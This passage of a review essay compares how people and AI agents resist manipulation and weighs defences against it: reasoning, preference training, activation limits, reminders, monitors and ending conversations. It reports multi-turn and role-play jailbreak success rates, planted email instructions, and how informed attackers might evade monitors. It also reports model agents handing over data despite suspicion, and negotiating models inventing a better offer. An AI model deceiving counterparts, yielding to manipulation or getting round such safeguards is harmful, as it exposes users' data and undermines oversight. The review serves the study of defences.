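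Agents instructed to stop and consider whether a site was safe still submitted sensitive data in 35.9% of the sessions in which they voiced suspicion and 66.1% of those in which they did not. The overall rate under this instruction was 49.4%, which implies that they voiced suspicion in about 55% of sessions. Roy and colleagues present the 30.2-point difference as their main finding, but a larger difference would have been better, since it would mean that suspicious agents held back more often. The failure is that agents who voiced suspicion still submitted data in 35.9% of sessions, a rate that would be zero if they always noticed in time and acted on their suspicions.

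Some of those agents may have noticed the risk too late. In the session that gave the paper its title, Llama 4 Scout stated its suspicion only after submitting a social security number and card details. The 45% in *ScamWorld* is better evidence that agents go ahead despite recognizing a risk, because it includes only risks the agent named before the final step.

The two studies also differ in what agents gave away. In *ScamWorld*, agents went ahead with 28% of scams involving payments but only 2% of those targeting passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The models in *ScamWorld* are newer, and their developers may have trained them to protect such data. But the tasks also differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from training.

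Neither study measured how often people would have fallen for the same sites. Roy and colleagues asked 16 reviewers to tell their fake sites from captures of real phishing pages, and the reviewers were right 47.5% of the time. This shows that the fakes looked realistic, but not that people would have handed over their data. Like models, people can notice a trick and still fall for it, as Tang and colleagues point out from earlier research.

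The distinction between judging and acting therefore explains much of the difference in results between the fraud-advice experiment and *DECEPTICON*. An investment adviser's whole task is to assess the offer, while an agent buying a product can treat a warning sign as one more step toward checkout. People's experience with the two tasks also differs, since most adults have years of practice with pop-ups and online checkouts but little with assessing investment funds.

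### Bargaining and deception games

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which people haggled with model agents over the price of a car. Like Claudius's customers, these people found weaknesses, and they developed "hacking" techniques to exploit the agents' habits. About 60% of the negotiations ended in a deal, but that figure does not measure how much money the techniques gained.

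Other studies compared people and models without having them bargain against each other. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared records of people negotiating over a house with negotiations between copies of the same model, using four small OpenAI models under similar instructions. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between these limits. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini typically settled at the seller's minimum of $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire benefit.

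Some of the model sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. Nobody had set out to manipulate them, since the buyer was another copy of the same model. A hostile buyer could have exploited this by waiting. The models could also be dishonest. The model listed as GPT-o4-mini invented a better alternative offer in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

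Results were less one-sided in larger groups. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and models in a multiplayer bargaining game. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), groups of people and groups of models earned similar totals. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people conceded less and had more proposals rejected. Being ready to agree works well among cooperative players, but these totals do not show how a model would fare against a person trying to exploit it.

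In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested could work out what the other side in a negotiation wanted but did not reliably use that knowledge to get a better deal. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. This suggests that a person might exploit a model by starting with an extreme offer, though the study included only models.

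Models may be better at deceiving than at resisting deception. In the party game Mafia, a few players secretly work against the rest and lie to avoid discovery. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) reports that these players were harder to identify from transcripts of games between models than from those between people. The result is relevant because attackers can use models too, although it does not measure resistance.

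### How long the tests lasted

Fatigue is where the advantage argument is most plausible, but these experiments barely tested it.

| Test | Length |
|---|---|
| Fraud advice | Up to 3 turns |
| House negotiation | About 5 or 6 rounds of offers |
| *DECEPTICON* | At most 15 steps per task |
| *ScamWorld* | At most 60 actions per task, but about 3 on average |
| *SusBench* | 10 to 20 separate tasks in about 45 minutes, for people |
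| Tang and colleagues | 16 separate tasks in about an hour, for people |

Even the sessions of 45 minutes or an hour did not put people under continuous pressure, because each task started afresh on a different page. Tang and colleagues also varied the order of the tasks to reduce the effects of fatigue. That made their comparison of designs fairer, but it also reduced the influence of a weakness that models are supposed to lack.

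The much longer tests of models had no human comparison. The share of safe replies from Salmani and Lewis's models kept falling over about 100 messages, even though models cannot get tired. It is unknown whether a person would have failed sooner.

Fatigue may also sometimes protect people. Someone who is bored or annoyed can hang up, and Tang and colleagues count leaving a frustrating website as successfully avoiding a dark pattern. They explicitly allowed their agents to stop, but the four agents built on general-purpose models did so only when they could not complete the task. If a model answers every message, an attacker can try as many times as the surrounding software allows.

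A fair test of endurance would put people and models through the same attack for several hours, with the same knowledge and the same freedom to leave. The people would need something real to lose, within ethical limits, so that fear and greed could affect their decisions. Researchers would compare the risk of a first failure at each stage and keep separate counts of people who left and people who stayed and resisted.

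Models don't tire, which is most clearly useful when the aim is to keep a conversation going. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) studies models that pose as victims to keep scammers talking and collect information about their operations. The model has no savings to lose, and it takes up time that a human scammer could otherwise spend on real victims. But scammers are also starting to use models, which don't tire either, to run their conversations and screen out fake victims.

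## Trials of countermeasures

Several countermeasures have made models harder to manipulate in trials, but most have drawbacks, and researchers have rarely tested them against attackers who knew about the defence. CAISI found that an attack tailored to its target can be much stronger than a standard one, so such tests matter.

### Reasoning before the reply

In reasoning mode, a model can check a claim or detect where a series of requests is leading before it replies. The table compares results with less and more reasoning. Yang and colleagues measured yielding, Conley and Chang and Young measured attack success, and Cuvin and colleagues measured how often dark patterns worked.

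| Model | Measure | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yielding on deep puzzles | 19.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yielding on deep puzzles | 12.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yielding on personal choices | 44.2% | 25.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Multi-turn attack success | 88.3% | 43.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Multi-turn attack success | 97% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Dark patterns that worked | 37.6% | 71.2% |

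Reasoning probably stopped the models from yielding on puzzles because it let them solve the puzzles. Before any pressure, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24.4% of the deep puzzles correctly without reasoning and 98.1% with maximum reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 100%.

Claude's improvement under pressure is smaller than it appears in the table. At maximum reasoning, its replies to 14 questions, mostly the largest puzzles and equation systems, exceeded the limit of 64,000 tokens, and Yang and colleagues excluded them. In the conversations they could compare directly, Claude's yielding on deep puzzles fell by 7.8 percentage points. The long replies also show that this defence takes time and computing power.

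Conley and Chang changed only Grok's reasoning setting. With reasoning enabled, its multi-turn failure rate fell by 44.83 points, a drop too large to be explained by chance. The rate was still the third highest of the 15 models in the audit.

The Kimi comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well, because Kimi K2 Thinking is a separate release and differences in training may explain part of the gap. Young treats it as a test of reasoning alone because the two versions share an architecture. The attack program sent Kimi K2 Thinking about twice as many messages as the standard version, so the Thinking version did not face a lighter attack.

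By contrast, the dark pattern worked more often on Gemini when the agent had a larger reasoning allowance, but reasoning may not have made the agent easier to deceive. With a small allowance, the agent completed the user's task in 16.4% of runs and the dark pattern worked in 37.6%, so at least 46% of runs ended in neither outcome. With a large allowance, the figures were 26.9% and 71.2%. If no run counted as both, the dark pattern worked in 70% of the runs that reached either outcome with the small allowance, and in 73% with the large one. As with the larger Qwen models, longer reasoning may mainly have helped the agent get far enough into the task to be deceived.

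Even on that interpretation, reasoning protected neither Gemini nor OpenAI's o3. The difference most likely depends on whether the model can check the claim. A model can check an answer against a puzzle's clues, or a harmful request against the rules it learned in training, but a seller's page offers no independent evidence about the product. Results were mixed for personal choices, which have no correct answer to check. With reasoning, Claude endorsed the user's preference less often, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rate stayed at about 90%.

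Researchers could test this explanation by giving the shopping agent independent reviews. More reasoning should then make it harder to deceive.

### Reasoning models that still change their answers

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) challenged nine reasoning models on multiple-choice questions they had answered correctly. Each model faced eight different challenges per question, in random order, such as a claim of expertise or a suggested wrong answer. Eight of the nine models were more consistent than GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a different model and older than most of the nine, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

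The nine models also differed greatly. GPT-OSS 120B kept its correct answer through all eight challenges on 95% of questions, but Claude 4.5 did so on only 48%. Claude returned to the correct answer and kept it in about half of the conversations in which it had changed its answer. Many of the questions tested general knowledge, which a model must recall and often cannot verify by reasoning longer. This may be why reasoning protected these answers less than the puzzle answers.

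Li and colleagues call one failure "reasoning fatigue", a decline in the quality of reasoning in later rounds. They identified it mainly from answers that kept switching. For each of the nine models, the number of fatigue cases equals the number of conversations with repeated switching, so "fatigue" is only another name for that pattern, not evidence that models tire.

Li and colleagues also tested a defence based on the model's confidence. The software calculates the probability the model assigned to its own answer and adds that score to the conversation history for the model to use. In earlier work, this had helped models without reasoning. In the new test, confidence averaged 96.1% and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A correct answer had a higher score than a wrong one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

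Average accuracy under pressure was 98.5% without the defence, 98.3% with it and 98.9% when the scores were random numbers. These differences are too small to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that random scores work better than real ones, and the defence could have raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. The weak link between confidence and accuracy is a stronger reason to doubt the defence.

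None of these trials used an attacker that targeted the model's reasoning. The attackers in the two audits adapted to the model's replies but used general methods. Young warns that the benefit may disappear against attacks aimed at reasoning, and cites one that hijacked a model's visible reasoning and cut refusals from 98% to below 2%. Young also cites work in which reasoning models became safer when researchers switched their reasoning off.

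### Training for firmness and openness

Developers can also train a model to hold its position, but it may then stop accepting corrections. In an invented example, users challenge 100 of an assistant's answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Whenever an answer is wrong, the user offers the correct one.

| | Assistant keeps its answer | Assistant changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, user wrong | 72 | 8 |
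| Assistant wrong, user right | 4 | 16 |

The assistant ends with 88 correct answers, 72 that it kept and 16 that it corrected. If training stopped it from ever changing an answer, it would save the 8 in the top row but lose the 16 in the bottom row, and end with 80. A test that only pushed the assistant toward wrong answers would cover just the top row, where the score would rise from 90% to 100%.

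Tan and colleagues tried to train a model both to resist wrong answers and to accept valid corrections. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of replies and adjusts it to favour the better one. One version learned only from dialogues in which the user pushed a wrong answer and the better reply rejected it. A second, balanced version also learned from dialogues in which the user was right and the better reply accepted the correction. For comparison, they prompted the original model to be cautious, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by errors.

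| Version | Safety: correct answers abandoned | Safety: valid corrections accepted | Knowledge: correct answers abandoned | Knowledge: valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2% | 71.7% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 81.1% | 87.3% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| Trained only to resist | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Balanced training | 14.0% | 70.3% | 73.5% | 89.4% |

Balanced training, unlike training only for resistance, worked well on safety questions, where the model kept most of its correct answers and still accepted about as many corrections as before. On knowledge questions, the model abandoned nearly three-quarters of its correct answers even after balanced training.

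A model can often recognise a safe answer from its content, regardless of who argues for it, but it needs subject knowledge to recognise a correct answer to a professional exam question. This small model mostly lacked that knowledge, since it got only about 37% of those questions right before any pressure. Training can teach a model to weigh a claim before accepting it, but probably cannot supply the knowledge needed to weigh it well.

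*AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), an article from A*STAR, the Singapore research agency where some of the team work, reports that balanced training raised accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54% on safety questions and from 1.25% to 9.93% on knowledge questions. Part of the safety gain came from better initial answers, as accuracy before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89%.

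Tan and colleagues held back half of the questions for testing, but the persuasive messages in both halves came from the same process and used the same techniques. The trained model did not face an attacker who knew about its training and could look for a kind of argument that the training had not covered.

### Limits on a model's activations

A developer with access to a model's internal numbers can stop them from moving too far from the assistant character. If h is the model's list of activations, v is a direction of length 1 that points towards the assistant, and τ is the lowest score allowed, the software replaces h with

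h + v × max(τ − h·v, 0)

In the earlier two-number example, the direction (0.6, −0.8) pointed from rude replies to polite ones. Suppose the lowest score allowed is 0. A reply at (1, 2) scores 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, which is 1 too low, so the software adds 1 × (0.6, −0.8) and moves it to (1.6, 1.2), which scores 0. A reply at (3, 2) scores 0.2, so the software leaves it unchanged.

The study that identified the Assistant Axis tested such a limit on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The limit was close to the average score of a normal assistant reply and applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the limit, these jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time across the study's models, so a 60% cut would still leave success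 rates of roughly 26–35%.

The true benefit may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers chose the best of many combinations of layers and limits using the same jailbreaks and ability tests they used to measure it. They then checked the chosen setting on a few longer conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious. The unmodified model encouraged the belief, while the limited one answered more cautiously. But the researchers replayed the user's original messages, so the user could not respond to the new answers.

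The limit was not tested against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could avoid role-play and present the request as ordinary work, since a model may do harm without leaving the assistant character. For example, an agent that follows instructions planted in an email may be behaving like a helpful assistant. The limit also may not correct every kind of drift. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen back towards its normal position on the axis, its answers did not become more assistant-like.

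### Reminders, summaries and resets

Reminders don't require access to a model's activations, so any developer can use them. Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange after a long coding session. The exchange reminded the model of its role and showed the kind of answer they wanted. This restored the assistant's usual manner in nearly all the models they measured, and the effect did not detectably fade over the periods they tested.

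The content of the reminder may matter less than the interruption. Results from placebo exchanges suggested that the effect was partly a general reset of tone. Such a reset would still be useful to a developer, but it gives little reason to think that a reminder would strengthen a refusal.

Many coding agents automatically shorten their history by replacing the older parts with a summary, but this did not reliably remove the drift. In one session with six summaries, Ding and colleagues could measure the model after five of them, and none closed the gap between the model's results with the real session and with meaningless filler. Some models drifted after only a few steps, so even a short summary may preserve enough of the session to cause drift.

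Wiping the history completely has drawbacks. In Ding and colleagues' tests, models continuing a coding task used their tools more accurately when they kept its history. A reset can also discard genuine corrections, as Dutta and colleagues' automatic recheck did.

Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder for models playing students with ADHD. A fixed two-sentence reminder reduced drift by 22–27%, less than repeating the full instructions did. In the most successful version, a second model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a specific correction, which reduced drift by 87%. Sending reminders only when drift appeared worked no better than sending them on a schedule.

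The 87% probably overstates the benefit of specific corrections. The second model received scores on the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure drift, so it could correct exactly what they would measure. A fairer test would use a separate measure of the student's character.

Neither study tested its reminders against a hostile user, who could argue against them in the next message. The reminders in both studies protected a manner of speaking or an assigned role, which matters less than a safety rule.

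### Monitors outside the model

A second model can watch for manipulation and warn the first. Cuvin and colleagues gave their web agents a monitor that checked each page, identified any dark pattern and told the agent to avoid it. On average, this reduced the success of dark patterns by 28.6%, compared with 12% when the agent's instructions described dark patterns and gave examples. The agents also completed 58.3% of their tasks with the monitor, up from 23.4% with no defence.

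The monitor worked best against false urgency and fake popularity, which are easy to see. Against misdirection, it did worse than the written instructions. Some agents received a correct warning but still reasoned their way into falling for the manipulation. The trial used the same designs with and without the monitor, so it does not show how well the monitor would work against pages designed to evade it.

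A chatbot monitor has to check more than the latest message. The restaurant owner in the first section asked for "just an opening sentence", which was harmless on its own. A classifier given the whole conversation could detect that this message continued a request the assistant had already refused twice.

The main drawback of such a classifier is false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose 10 in 100,000 conversations are attacks, and a classifier catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 109 conversations, and about 100 of them would be innocent. A developer that blocked every flagged conversation would mostly be blocking ordinary users, so it might need a milder response, such as having a slower, more accurate model check those conversations.

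The bug bounty for Claude Fable 5, in which testers found no universal jailbreak, was much closer than the other trials to a test against informed attackers. But it tested the whole system, so it does not show how much of the protection came from reading earlier turns.

Some defences work only while attackers are unaware of them. Young cites one, ProAct, which sends attackers harmless replies that look like successes so that they stop trying. It reportedly cut multi-turn attack success to below 5%. An attacker who knew about it could check whether an apparent success was real and keep trying if it was not.

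### Ending the conversation

Since August 2025, Anthropic has let some Claude models end a conversation in its consumer app, as a last resort when a user is persistently abusive or keeps asking for extremely harmful material. The user can start a new chat immediately. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly out of concern for the possible welfare of its models, and did not report attack success rates in its announcement.

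How much protection a model would get from ending conversations depends on why long attacks succeed. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success and the model ends the conversation after three attempts, an attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding in one conversation. But 17 such conversations allow 51 attempts and a 93% chance of at least one success, the same as in a single conversation of 51 turns. In this case, the feature would delay the attacker only by the time it takes to open new chats.

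Ending the conversation would help more when the model has already made small concessions, or when an attacker is working up to a request in steps, because a new chat erases that progress. It could also protect users who aren't attackers, such as Allan Brooks, whose conversation with ChatGPT kept reinforcing a false story. But a sudden ending could harm a user in distress who needs help.

Ending the conversation could even help the attacker if the model has refused every request so far. In the cybersecurity experiment, earlier refusals made models less likely to comply, and starting a new chat would remove those refusals from the history.
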